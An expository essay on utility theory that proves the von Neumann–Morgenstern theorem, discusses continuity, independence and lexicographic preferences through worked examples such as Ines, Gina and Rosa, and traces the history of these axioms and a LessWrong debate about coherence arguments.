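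Any bundle ranked between (a, 1) and (a, 0) must contain exactly a litres of water. Ines would therefore need a separate benchmark for every amount of water, so no countable set of benchmarks is enough. Fishburn acknowledges that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation, which makes it hard to present as a requirement of rationality.

When preferences are transitive but have gaps, the condition is sufficient for a one-way representation but not necessary. In another of Fishburn's examples, an agent prefers one number to another only if it is larger by a whole number. It prefers 3.7 to 2.7 but has not ranked 3.7 against 3.5. Using each number as its own utility gives a one-way representation. But an order-dense set would have to contain x or x + 1 for every number x, because no other number lies between them in the agent's preferences, so the set would have to be uncountable.

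Gorno and Monteiro describe a necessary and sufficient condition for transitive preferences to have a representation that respects strict preference and indifference. There must be a countable list of standards with two properties. If an option meets a standard, every option at least as good must meet it too. And whenever x ≻ y, x must meet some standard that y fails. An option's utility is then the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over the standards it meets, where n is the standard's position in the list. In the example of the whole-number differences, the standards can be "at least q", with one for each fraction q.

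### Continuous preferences

Economists often guarantee a utility function by assuming that preferences are *continuous*. This means that whenever x ≻ y, every bundle close enough to x is better than every bundle close enough to y. Ines's preferences are not continuous. She prefers half a litre of water with a litre of wine to half a litre of water alone, but removing any water from the first bundle, however little, reverses her preference.

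Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of finitely many goods have a continuous utility function, meaning one that changes only slightly when the bundle changes slightly. Dean's proof of a simpler version shows where continuity is needed. Suppose x and y are bundles of water and wine with x ≻ y, and no bundle is both worse than x and better than y. The bundle halfway between them in quantity must then be at least as good as x or no better than y. Replace x with it in the first case and y in the second, and repeat. The two bundles approach a single bundle z, and by continuity z ≽ x and y ≽ z for the original x and y. Transitivity gives y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y.

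So some bundle lies strictly between x and y. By continuity, so do all bundles close enough to it, including one whose quantities are both fractions. There are countably many such bundles, so they form a countable order-dense set. Debreu obtained a continuous utility function by showing that we can renumber the options to remove any jumps that the ranking doesn't require.

Economists since Pareto and Fisher had taken the existence of a utility function for granted until Herman Wold stated sufficient conditions in 1943, according to a remark by Arrow and Hahn quoted in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021). In 1941, the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg had published a more abstract result for agents that are never indifferent between different options. It applies when the set of options is *connected*, meaning that it does not split into separate pieces. Debreu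 extended it to agents that can be indifferent. *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* states this result with the further condition that the set is *separable*, meaning that some countable selection of options comes arbitrarily close to every option.

These theorems depend on what counts as "close". *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) considers lexicographic preferences when "close" means close in the ranking. Then the bundles near (1/2, 1/2) all contain exactly half a litre of water. By this standard Ines's preferences are continuous, but they still have no utility function, because no countable selection of bundles now comes close to all the others.

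A utility function doesn't require continuity either. Suppose Tom has to drive home. He prefers more wine to less up to the legal limit, but considers any amount above the limit worse than none. If the limit is one glass and he can have up to two, we can set the utility of each amount equal to the number of glasses, minus 10 if it is over the limit. This represents his preferences, but every utility function that does so jumps at the limit.

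### Two assumptions with one name

The VNM theorem also has a continuity axiom, but it concerns probabilities. If L ≻ M ≻ N, some mixture of L and N must be better than M and some other mixture must be worse. Uyanik and Khan explain that this axiom relies only on the closeness of numbers between 0 and 1, whereas continuity in Debreu's theorem needs a notion of closeness between the options.

An agent can satisfy either condition and violate the other. Beth would violate VNM continuity if she preferred pineapple to every lottery between onion and mushroom, even though her ranking of the three slices does not involve closeness. If Tom ranked lotteries over amounts of wine by their average utility, he would satisfy VNM continuity, even though his preferences among sure amounts are not continuous.

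The two conditions are easy to confuse in Ines's case. Her preferences among lotteries can't satisfy all the VNM axioms, because the theorem would then give her a utility function for sure bundles, and she has none. If those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, they must violate VNM continuity, so she violates both conditions.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay confused them in this way. One pointed out that complete and transitive preferences among sure options can lack a utility function. Another, who had brought up the VNM axioms earlier, replied that such preferences are lexicographic and violate "the continuity axiom". But the VNM continuity axiom places no condition on preferences among sure options. The second commenter also claimed that an agent who violates any of the VNM axioms has no utility function. Such an agent has no expected utility function but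 can still have an ordinal one, as Beth's scores of 3, 2 and 1 show.

A third commenter defended the axiom by saying that all computable functions are continuous, then added that the axiom is not the same as the assumption that utility is continuous. The theorem he had in mind concerns programs that receive real numbers as endless strings of digits. Such a program has to produce each approximation of its output after reading finitely many digits, so it can't compute a function that jumps at exactly 1. After it has read 1.0000, a later digit could still be nonzero.

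Even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't support the VNM axiom, since Tom can satisfy that axiom with a discontinuous utility function. The theorem also doesn't apply when the inputs are finite. A program can compare two pairs of fractions lexicographically, or check whether a lottery's stated chance of mushroom is zero. The second commenter objected that if a computable agent could not have discontinuous utilities, that might be a reason for it not to use a utility function.

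The third commenter suggested that an agent with a discontinuous utility function might get stuck at the jump, and that someone could perhaps exploit this. But an agent with continuous preferences has a similar problem. If it prefers more water to less, and has to compare two amounts by reading endless strings of identical digits, it can never establish that the amounts are equal.

### Whether the missing function matters

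Nobody can exploit Ines through a cycle of trades. If she accepts only trades that give her something at least as good as what she has, then by transitivity she ends with something at least as good as what she started with, so she can't end up with her original bundle less a payment. Someone could get a litre of wine from her for a drop of water, but she would consider that a good trade.

She can also plan ahead without difficulty. A finite series of offers involves only finitely many bundles, and a utility function can represent her preferences among those. No such series can distinguish her from a utility maximiser, so no money pump of this kind can show that her preferences are defective. Fishburn makes a related point in his later book. He considers VNM continuity more a concession to the real number system than an intuitive requirement of rationality, though he finds some common sense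 in it.

Real choosers probably never face an uncountable set of sure options. Prices come in whole pennies, and scales show only so many digits. Anything that a person can describe or a computer can store corresponds to a finite string of symbols, and we can list all such strings by length and then alphabetically. If Ines could consider only bundles described in this way, she would have a utility function. But her preferences would be just as extreme as before. If the bundles included every fraction of a litre, the function would have to jump at every amount of water.

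Uncountable sets are harder to avoid in ethical theories about an endless future. Gorno and Monteiro discuss a theorem of Basu and Mitra about infinite sequences of generations. Suppose one sequence is better than another if some generation is better off and none is worse off, and two sequences are equally good if they differ only in that finitely many generations have traded places. The theorem says that no function assigning a real number to each sequence can satisfy both principles.

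Lotteries are a more ordinary case. Even with Beth's three slices, each probability from 0 to 1 gives a different lottery between onion and mushroom. A complete and transitive ranking of lotteries over the slices can therefore lack even an ordinal utility function. For example, no such function exists if Beth first minimises the chance of mushroom and considers the chance of onion only to break ties.

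## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says and how it is proved

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem assumes completeness and transitivity and adds two conditions on lotteries, independence and continuity. An agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy all four conditions ranks every lottery by the average utility of its outcomes.

### Lotteries and mixtures

The theorem starts with a set of outcomes, such as a slice of onion, pineapple or mushroom pizza, and all the lotteries over them. The probabilities are given, so the agent doesn't have to estimate them.

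Lotteries can themselves be prizes. Suppose the agent gets a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of onion and a 40 per cent chance of mushroom if a fair coin lands heads, and gets mushroom if it lands tails. The overall chances are 30 per cent for onion and 70 per cent for mushroom, and the theory treats this two-stage lottery as identical to a single lottery with those chances. For any lotteries L and M and any p strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture pL + (1 − p)M gives each outcome a probability of p times its probability in L plus (1 − p) times its probability in M.

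*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this reduction of compound lotteries as a fifth axiom, whereas Fishburn includes it in the definition of a mixture. Either way, the theory can't represent the preferences of someone who prefers the two-stage version because they enjoy the suspense, unless we count the suspense as part of the outcome.

### The four axioms

*Completeness* requires the agent to rank every pair of lotteries. This is much more demanding than ranking three slices, because there are infinitely many lotteries over those slices. Someone who can rank the slices still violates completeness if they have no view on how pineapple compares with a lottery with a 65 per cent chance of onion and a 35 per cent chance of mushroom.

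*Transitivity* forbids Carl's cycle, since a sure slice is a lottery with probability 1. It also forbids weak cycles that involve only probabilities. Suppose someone will get either onion or mushroom, and is indifferent to any difference of one percentage point in the chance of onion, such as 50 per cent versus 51. If they still prefer certain onion to certain mushroom, their preferences are intransitive.

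*Independence* requires that if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every lottery N and every probability p > 0. Hal violates it. He prefers onion to pineapple, but he prefers a coin flip between pineapple and mushroom to a coin flip between onion and mushroom, because narrowly missing an onion slice would spoil the mushroom for him. The usual defence of the axiom is that only one side of the coin will come up. If it lands tails, Hal gets mushroom whichever flip he chose, and if it lands heads, he gets the slice he prefers only if he chose the flip with onion. Hal could reply that mushroom after a near miss is a different outcome from ordinary mushroom.

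*Continuity* requires that if L ≻ M ≻ N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. A vegetarian who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to ham violates it if she would choose pineapple over any lottery between onion and ham, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of ham. Someone with the same ranking also violates it if he would give up pineapple for any such lottery, however small the chance of onion.

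Fishburn arrives at three axioms by combining completeness and transitivity. He defines indifference as the absence of a strict preference in either direction, so every preferential gap counts as indifference. He then requires that if L is not better than M, and M is not better than N, then L is not better than N. Nora, who can't rank her wedding album against a Fabergé egg, violates this requirement, even though none of Fishburn's axioms is named "completeness". For her, the egg with a dollar isn't better than the album, and the album isn't better than the egg, but the egg with a dollar is better than the egg.

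### The theorem and its easy direction

Let u be a function that gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The functions that represent the same preferences in this way are exactly those of the form au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive.

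It is easy to show that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold, as they do for any exact representation. For the other two axioms, note that the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts:

EU(pL + (1 − p)N) = pEU(L) + (1 − p)EU(N).

If EU(L) > EU(M), multiplying both sides by p and adding (1 − p)EU(N) preserves the inequality, so independence holds. If EU(L) > EU(M) > EU(N), the expected utility of the mixture pL + (1 − p)N approaches EU(L) as p approaches 1 and EU(N) as p approaches 0. Some mixtures are therefore better than M and others are worse, which is continuity.

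### From the axioms to a utility function

The harder direction is deriving the utilities from the axioms. The following proof is for finitely many outcomes. It uses the same main steps as Fishburn's more general proof, but has a shorter argument that equally good prizes can be substituted for each other.

By completeness and transitivity, there is a best outcome, at least as good as all the others, and a worst outcome, at least as bad as all the others. If these are equally good, the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, and it must also be indifferent among all the lotteries. Suppose A and B are equally good, but a lottery M, which gives A with probability p and B otherwise, is better than both. Getting M whichever way a coin lands is the same as getting M. If the coin lands heads with probability p, then by independence, replacing M with A on heads makes the agent worse off, and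 replacing M with B on tails makes it worse off again. But the result is M, which can't be worse than itself. The same reasoning shows that M can't be worse than A and B, and the argument extends to lotteries over more outcomes by adding them one at a time. So when the best and worst outcomes are equally good, any constant function is a utility function.

Suppose from now on that the best outcome is strictly better than the worst, and let G(p) be the lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

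**A higher chance of the best outcome is better.** Let p > q. Replacing the best outcome in G(p) with the worst leaves the worst outcome for certain, so by independence G(p) is better than the worst outcome. (If p = 1, we already know this.) This proves the case q = 0, since G(0) is the worst outcome. If q is positive, G(q) is a mixture that gives G(p) with probability q/p and the worst outcome otherwise. For example, a 20 per cent chance of the best outcome is the same as a 40 per cent chance of playing a lottery that gives a 50 per cent chance of it. Replacing the worst outcome in the mixture for G(q) with G(p) leaves G(p) for certain. Since G(p) is better than the worst outcome, independence implies that G(p) ≻ G(q).

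**Every outcome has a matching lottery.** If x is as good as the best outcome, G(1) matches it, and if x is as bad as the worst, G(0) does. Suppose x is strictly between them. By completeness, each G(p) is better than x, worse than x or equally good. By transitivity and the previous step, if G(p) is better than x, so is every lottery with a higher p, and if G(p) is worse than x, so is every lottery with a lower p. So there is a number r such that G(p) is worse than x whenever p is below r and better than x whenever p is above r.

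Continuity implies that x ~ G(r). If G(r) were better than x, then since x is better than the worst outcome, some mixture of G(r) with the worst outcome would still be better than x. That mixture is a lottery G(s) with s < r, so the probabilities that are too low would end at s or earlier, not at r. If G(r) were worse than x, some mixture of G(r) with the best outcome would still be worse than x, so some probabilities above r would also be too low. No other probability gives a match, because G(p) and G(r) are not equally good when p differs from r. We define u(x) as r.

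**We can substitute the match for the outcome.** Independence, as stated above, concerns strict preferences, so we have to show that it extends to indifference. Let M be the lottery that matches x, let L₁ = px + (1 − p)N and let L₂ = pM + (1 − p)N. Suppose x is worse than the best outcome, and that L₁ were better than L₂. Adding a small chance of the best outcome to M gives a lottery M′, which is better than M by independence and therefore better than x by transitivity. By independence again, replacing M with M′ in L₂ gives a lottery better than L₁, however small the added chance.

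Let K = p·best + (1 − p)N. The improved versions of L₂ are the mixtures of K with L₂, and we have shown that they are all better than L₁. By independence, K is better than L₁, so K ≻ L₁ ≻ L₂. By continuity, some mixture of K and L₂ is then worse than L₁, which is a contradiction, so L₁ is not better than L₂. The same argument with x and M exchanged shows that L₂ is not better than L₁, so by completeness they are equally good. If x is as good as the best outcome, we use small chances of the worst outcome in the same way.

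**The average falls out.** Take any lottery L and replace its outcomes one at a time with their matches. By the previous step and transitivity, the result is equally good as L. It contains only the best and worst outcomes, because outcome xᵢ, which had probability pᵢ, now contributes a chance pᵢu(xᵢ) of the best. Reducing the compound lottery gives

L ~ G(p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)) = G(EU(L)).

Any lottery L is therefore exactly as good as G(EU(L)), and any lottery M is exactly as good as G(EU(M)). Of these two G lotteries, the one with the higher chance of the best outcome is better, so L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

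The average utility appears in the proof only as the overall probability of the best outcome. Fishburn contrasts this with Daniel Bernoulli's theory, which assumes that people should average utilities.

### Gina's pizza

Gina ranks the slices as Beth does, with onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last. The seller offers her a choice between pineapple and various lotteries that give her either onion or mushroom. She takes the pineapple when the chance of onion is 60 per cent and the lottery when it is 80 per cent. At 70 per cent she is indifferent. Her utilities are therefore 1 for onion, 0.7 for pineapple and 0 for mushroom.

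These numbers determine her preferences in choices the seller hasn't yet offered. Take a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of onion, 50 per cent of pineapple and 30 per cent of mushroom. If we replace the pineapple with its match, its 50 per cent becomes 35 per cent onion and 15 per cent mushroom, for a total of 55 per cent onion and 45 per cent mushroom. If Gina satisfies the axioms, she will prefer a 60/40 lottery between onion and mushroom to this one. If she doesn't, the 0.7 records only one indifference and isn't a VNM utility.

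*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this point to answer the suspicion that the measurement is circular. The measurement assumes that Gina ranks lotteries by expected utility, but this isn't true by definition, because the method fails for an agent that violates the axioms. Scientists often measure a quantity they can't observe by assuming how it relates to things they can observe.

Squaring Gina's utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which are just as good as ordinal utilities but fail for lotteries:

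| Numbers for onion, pineapple, mushroom | Pineapple | 60/40 lottery between onion and mushroom | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Pineapple |
| Squared: 1, 0.49, 0 | 0.49 | 0.6 | Lottery |
| Multiplied by 10, plus 5: 15, 12, 5 | 12 | 11 | Pineapple |

Gina prefers the pineapple, so the squared numbers give the wrong answer. Squaring the averages instead of the slices' numbers would still rank all lotteries correctly (here, 0.49 is more than 0.36), but the results would no longer be averages of numbers attached to slices.

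We can add outcomes to the menu without changing the old numbers. Suppose Gina likes ham better than onion, and is indifferent between onion for certain and an even chance of ham or mushroom. Since onion has utility 1 and mushroom has utility 0, ham must have utility 2. Suppose she also likes anchovy less than mushroom, and is indifferent between mushroom for certain and a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of onion and a 75 per cent chance of anchovy. Then 0 = 0.25 + 0.75u(anchovy), so anchovy has utility −1/3. The best and worst outcomes no longer have utilities 1 and 0, but only because we chose a different zero and unit.

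### Why only the zero and the unit are free

If u′ = au + b with a > 0, each lottery's expected utility changes from EU(L) to a·EU(L) + b, so the ranking of lotteries doesn't change.

For the converse, let v be any other function whose averages represent the agent's preferences. Each outcome x is equally good as the lottery G(u(x)), so v must give them the same value:

v(x) = u(x)v(best) + (1 − u(x))v(worst) = (v(best) − v(worst))u(x) + v(worst).

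This has the form au(x) + b, where a = v(best) − v(worst) is positive because the agent prefers the best outcome to the worst.

Ratios between differences in utility are therefore facts about the agent. On every VNM scale, the difference in Gina's utility between mushroom and pineapple is 7/3 times the difference between pineapple and onion, so she will give up pineapple for a gamble between onion and mushroom only if the odds of getting onion are better than 7 to 3.

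### Larger sets of outcomes and other axioms

When there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst, as with sums of money of any size. Fishburn's proof then takes any two lotteries P ≻ Q and gives P utility 1 and Q utility 0. He uses matching lotteries to construct a utility function on each range of lotteries that includes both. Where two ranges overlap, their functions agree, because a lottery's matches determine its utility once those of P and Q are fixed. Any two lotteries belong to some such range, so the functions combine into one. The proof needs no separate condition like Debreu's countable order-dense set. However, Fishburn derives the formula for averaging the utilities of outcomes only for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes.

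Other sets of axioms lead to the same theorem. In 1953 Herstein and Milnor required independence only for ties and coin flips. If L ~ M, then an even mixture of L and N must be as good as an even mixture of M and N. Repeated coin flips extend this to quarters, eighths and so on. To compensate, they assumed a stronger form of continuity. If a mixture of L and N is at least as good as M at every probability in a sequence that approaches a limit, it must also be at least as good at the limit, and likewise for "no better than".

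Fishburn also gives axioms that don't mention transitivity. He keeps the coin-flip version of independence and a condition that guarantees matching lotteries, and adds *convexity*, which says that an agent that prefers L to both M and N also prefers L to every mixture of M and N. Corresponding rules apply when L is worse than both or as good as both. Together, these axioms rule out the coffee drinker's kind of indifference. Suppose L ~ M and M ~ N but L ≻ N, and let H be an even mixture of M and N. Independence makes H as good as N. Fishburn's conditions make L better than H, because L is better than one half of H and as good as the other. They also make an even mixture of L and N better than H, because L is better than H and N is as good as H. But L ~ M, so independence makes that mixture only as good as H, which is a contradiction. Here conditions on gambles rule out a pattern that transitivity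 usually rules out, which is one reason why counting axioms is a poor way to compare the VNM theorem with the circular-preferences argument.

### The missing axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book did not list independence among its axioms, and its first readers were confused about what the theorem assumed. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain that the book assumed independence implicitly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility" for a whole class of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent. They assumed that since lotteries can be mixed, these classes can be too. But the mixture of two classes is well defined only if it doesn't matter which lottery we pick from each. This condition is the substitution rule proved above, which is one version of independence.

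Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their procedure with measurement in physics. Experiments have established beyond dispute that replacing an object on a scale with another of the same mass doesn't change the total. Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding claim about preferences doesn't have the same empirical support, as many studies of choices between gambles show.

The book's axioms include part of the idea. One requires that if M is better than L, a mixture of the two is better than L, and another requires that such a mixture is worse than M. But neither axiom covers mixing L and M each with a third lottery, so Hal could accept both axioms and still change his mind about onion and pineapple when each comes with a chance of mushroom.

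The inventors of Mr. S. credited the example to Norman Dalkey. In 1949 he saw that the theory needed a further axiom if utilities were classes of equally good objects, but few people noticed. In 1950 Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence, in the same issue of the journal *Econometrica*. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) use letters and personal communications to argue that Nash probably found the condition on his own, while Marschak's paper came out of discussions with colleagues at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute.

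Economists still disagreed about whether the theorem needed the independence condition. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had claimed in 1948 that weaker conditions on mixtures of two lotteries were enough, but Paul Samuelson convinced Savage in 1950 that they were not. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud explained how the 1944 book had assumed independence. The most common version of the theorem today, with independence for strict preferences, comes from a 1967 paper by Jensen. Several authors later credited Samuelson with inventing the condition, though he had learned of it from Marschak.

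### What doesn't follow from the theorem

The proof does not show that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* divides the argument for maximising expected utility into three premises. The first is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The second is the theorem, which supplies a function u whose averages rank lotteries as the agent does. The third is that u is the agent's true utility function. Only the second premise is mathematical, so someone who thinks the vegetarian is reasonable can accept the proof and reject the first premise.

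The theorem also doesn't imply that agents calculate. Gina may choose by instinct and be unable to multiply 0.5 by 0.7. The number 0.7 describes her pattern of choices, and many thought processes could produce the same pattern. The theorem doesn't cover choices with unknown probabilities, such as a bet on a horse race. Savage later proved a theorem for those choices.

The third premise is harder to accept if "utility" means satisfaction or strength of preference. Suppose that for Omar, $40 is halfway between nothing and $100 on the kind of strength-of-preference scale Frisch and Lange proposed. Suppose also that he is indifferent between $30 for certain and a coin flip for $100 or nothing, so $30 is halfway on the VNM scale. If he is offered $35 or the coin flip, the flip has the higher average on the strength-of-preference scale, because $35 is below halfway there, but the $35 has the higher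 expected utility on the VNM scale.

Omar isn't inconsistent. Fishburn explains that both scales rank sure amounts the same way, and each is fixed once its zero and unit are chosen, but one need not be a rescaled version of the other. William Baumol called the VNM kind "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", since it gives meaning to differences while relying only on which lottery a person prefers. Fishburn blames the older associations of the word "utility" for some of the early confusion about the theory. The $5 difference between the two halfway points and Omar's $35 reflects how he chooses under risk, not how much he would enjoy the money.

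The theorem contains no trades, prices or sellers, so it doesn't imply that people who violate the axioms lose money. That needs a separate argument about what happens when they trade. Savage used one to persuade Samuelson that independence was a reasonable requirement, arguing that a bookmaker could exploit someone who violated it. Samuelson later found another argument more convincing. Someone who enters a lottery receives only one of its possible prizes, so the prizes can't make each other more valuable by being used together, as a left shoe and a right shoe do. Hal would answer that missing out on the onion slice can still make the mushroom slice worse.

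## Where the two results part

The LessWrong dispute over the two results began in June 2019, when John Wentworth claimed in a post on asset pricing that, without uncertainty, preferences are problematic if no utility function describes them. Said Achmiz objected in the comments that an argument against cycles supports only transitivity, which is one of the four VNM axioms, and that under the VNM theory an agent that violates any of the four has no utility function.

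Wentworth replied that he wasn't discussing the VNM theory. His agent ranks finitely many states of the world, all of them certain, and he wanted a function that encodes this ranking. Independence and VNM continuity are conditions on mixtures of lotteries, so nobody can state them without lotteries.

The rest of Wentworth's post fits this reply, since it is about how to get from a ranking of sure states to a weighted sum over uncertain ones, a step he thought the elementary arguments leave out. He wasn't claiming that an agent without circular preferences maximises expected utility.

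The table has two columns for sure options, because a one-way representation and an exact one need different assumptions.

| | One-way representation of sure options | Exact representation of sure options | VNM theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Finitely many sure options | Finitely many sure options | All lotteries over a set of outcomes |
| Are probabilities assumed? | No | No | Yes, each lottery comes with them |
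| No strict cycles | Necessary and sufficient | Follows from transitivity | Follows from transitivity |
| Completeness | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Transitivity | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Independence | Cannot be stated | Cannot be stated | Needed |
| VNM continuity | Cannot be stated | Cannot be stated | Needed |
| Conclusion | Preferred options get higher numbers | The numbers rank every pair as the agent does | The average of the outcomes' numbers ranks every pair of lotteries as the agent does |
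| Which other numbers fit | Any that keep the strict preferences in order | Any increasing transformation | Only those with a different zero or unit |

The proofs in the first two columns work whether the options are slices of pizza or lottery tickets. If an agent ranks finitely many lotteries without a cycle, we can number the lotteries so that preferred ones get higher numbers. But a lottery's number need not be a probability-weighted average of numbers for its prizes. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in 1953 that show the difference.

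### An agent that violates independence

Rosa makes two choices of the kind Allais had in mind.

| Rosa takes | Rosa turns down |
|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | A 90 per cent chance of $5 million |
| A 45 per cent chance of $5 million | A 50 per cent chance of $1 million |

She chooses this way because she doesn't want to risk a certain million, but if she may well get nothing either way, she would rather try for the larger prize.

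Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she maximised expected utility, her choices would imply

u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ and

0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀ > 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀.

Subtracting 0.5u₀ from both sides of the second inequality and doubling gives 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ > u₁, which contradicts the first. So no utilities fit Rosa's preferences, however much she values the extra $4 million. She violates independence because each option in the second row is a 50% chance of the matching option in the first row and a 50% chance of nothing, yet her preference reverses.

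She can still have a number for each lottery. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 1.3, and we multiply the prize's utility by a weight that depends on its probability.

| Lottery | Weight × utility | Number |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| 90 per cent chance of $5 million | 0.70 × 1.3 | 0.91 |
| 45 per cent chance of $5 million | 0.37 × 1.3 | 0.481 |
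| 50 per cent chance of $1 million | 0.40 × 1 | 0.40 |

The numbers match both of Rosa's choices. They also rank a 90 per cent chance of $5 million above a 45 per cent chance of it, as she surely would. Since she has no cycle among the four lotteries, any four numbers in the same order would work equally well. The weights have the advantage of suggesting a rule for other lotteries.

The rule needs care when a lottery has several prizes. Suppose Rosa has an even chance of $1,000,000 or $1,000,001. If we weighted each prize's probability separately, this lottery would score about 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, less than a certain million, even though it always pays at least that much. Fishburn explains that, under modest assumptions, rules that weight probabilities separately have this fault unless the weights equal the probabilities.

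The economist John Quiggin avoided the problem in 1982 by applying the weights to the chance of getting at least a certain amount. If w(p) is the weight for probability p, a lottery over Rosa's three amounts has the value

V = w(chance of at least $1 million) + 0.3 × w(chance of $5 million),

where 0.3 is the extra utility of $5 million over $1 million. For the four lotteries above, this gives the same numbers as before. If w increases continuously from 0 to 1, V ranks all lotteries over the three amounts. Rosa then satisfies completeness, transitivity and VNM continuity, and violates only independence.

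The same rule accommodates Allais's most famous example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In both cases, the choice is whether to exchange an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, so an expected utility maximiser would make the same decision each time. If w(0.10) = 0.10, w(0.11) = 0.11 and w(0.99) = 0.93, Quiggin's rule values the first two options at 1 and 0.96, and the other two at 0.13 and 0.11.

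Fishburn notes that in Quiggin's theory, preferences determine the weights, and they determine the utilities of outcomes up to the choice of zero and unit. So measuring utility on an interval scale doesn't require expected utility.

In 1979 Chew and MacCrimmon introduced a different rule, which puts the weights on outcomes instead of probabilities. Suppose Rosa averages the utilities 0, 1 and 1.3 but counts the chance of nothing three times. A 90 per cent chance of $5 million is then worth (0.9 × 1.3) / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.975, less than the 1 that a certain million is worth. A 45 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.279, and a 50 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.25. This rule also fits both choices, so we can't tell from them which rule Rosa uses, if either. Fishburn shows that preferences of this form also satisfy every VNM axiom except independence.

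### An agent that violates VNM continuity

Viktor's lotteries have three possible outcomes: he wins a prize, he gets nothing, or he dies. He always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of death, however small the difference. If the chances of death are equal, he prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the prize.

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent his ranking of the three sure outcomes exactly, but his ranking of lotteries doesn't have even a one-way representation. The proof for Ines, who ranked bundles by water first and wine second, also works here if chances of death replace amounts of water.

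His preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences in their chances of death and of the prize without reversing either. But they violate VNM continuity. He prefers the prize to getting nothing, and getting nothing to death, but he considers every mixture of the prize and death worse than getting nothing because it carries some risk of death. Fishburn gives the example of someone who prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and winning $1 to execution, but would not accept any risk of execution for the extra dollar.

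We can still describe Viktor's preferences with averages if we use two utility functions. The first gives −1 to death and 0 to the other outcomes, and the second gives 1 to the prize and 0 to the others. Viktor maximises the average of the first and uses the average of the second to break ties. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned that one could drop continuity, and Hausner worked out the resulting theory in 1954. According to Fishburn, describing an agent with finitely many outcomes takes fewer such functions than there are outcomes, so two are always enough for three outcomes.

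Any agent that violates VNM continuity but satisfies the other three axioms lacks a utility function for lotteries, for the same reason Viktor does. For example, such an agent might have the preferences L ≻ M ≻ N but prefer no mixture of L and N to M.

1. For any probability q between 0 and 1, consider the lottery that gives N with probability q and L otherwise, and the lottery that gives N with probability q and M otherwise. By independence, the agent prefers the one with L, so there is an interval between their utilities.
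2. M is better than every mixture of L and N. It is at least as good as all of them, and for any given mixture there is a better one with a little more L.
3. Now take a higher probability q′. The lottery that gives N with probability q′ and L otherwise is the same as getting N with probability q and some mixture of L and N otherwise. By step 2 and independence, it is worse than getting N with probability q and M otherwise. The interval for q′ therefore lies below the interval for q.

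So there is a separate interval for every q, which is impossible. If instead no mixture of L and N is worse than M, the same argument works with L and N exchanged and the preferences reversed.

This depends on allowing every probability. If Viktor considered only probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, there would be countably many lotteries, and he would have an ordinal utility function. But he still wouldn't have an expected utility function. That function would have to assign a higher utility to getting nothing than to any gamble between the prize and death, however small the chance of death. The gamble's utility is the average of the utilities of the prize and death, weighted by their probabilities. As the chance of death shrinks, this average approaches the utility of the prize, so getting nothing would need at least as much utility as the prize, even though Viktor prefers the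 prize.

### Agents with gaps

Aumann's drinker has not ranked cocoa against some gambles between coffee and tea. He has two utility functions. Both give coffee 0 and tea 1, but one gives cocoa 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3. Suppose he prefers one lottery to another exactly when both functions give it a higher average utility, and is indifferent exactly when the two lotteries have equal averages under both. Then he satisfies transitivity, independence and VNM continuity, and violates only completeness.

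If we set the utility of cocoa to 0.5 instead, the new function is a weighted average of the other two. Whenever both of them give one lottery a higher expected utility than another, the new function does too, so it is a one-way expected-utility representation. It also ranks a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of tea above cocoa, although the drinker has no preference between them.

Since the VNM theorem is an "if and only if", *There are no coherence theorems* concludes that an agent that violates any of the four axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. This is true of exact representations, but the cocoa drinker violates an axiom and still has a one-way representation.

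Bossert and Suzumura also weaken transitivity to Suzumura consistency, which only rules out weak cycles. They assume that every lottery is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and that among those lotteries a higher chance of the best outcome is better. They prove that we can then give each lottery a number that respects the agent's strict preferences and indifferences, even if the agent can't compare some lotteries. If the agent also satisfies a form of independence, the number is the average utility of the lottery's outcomes.

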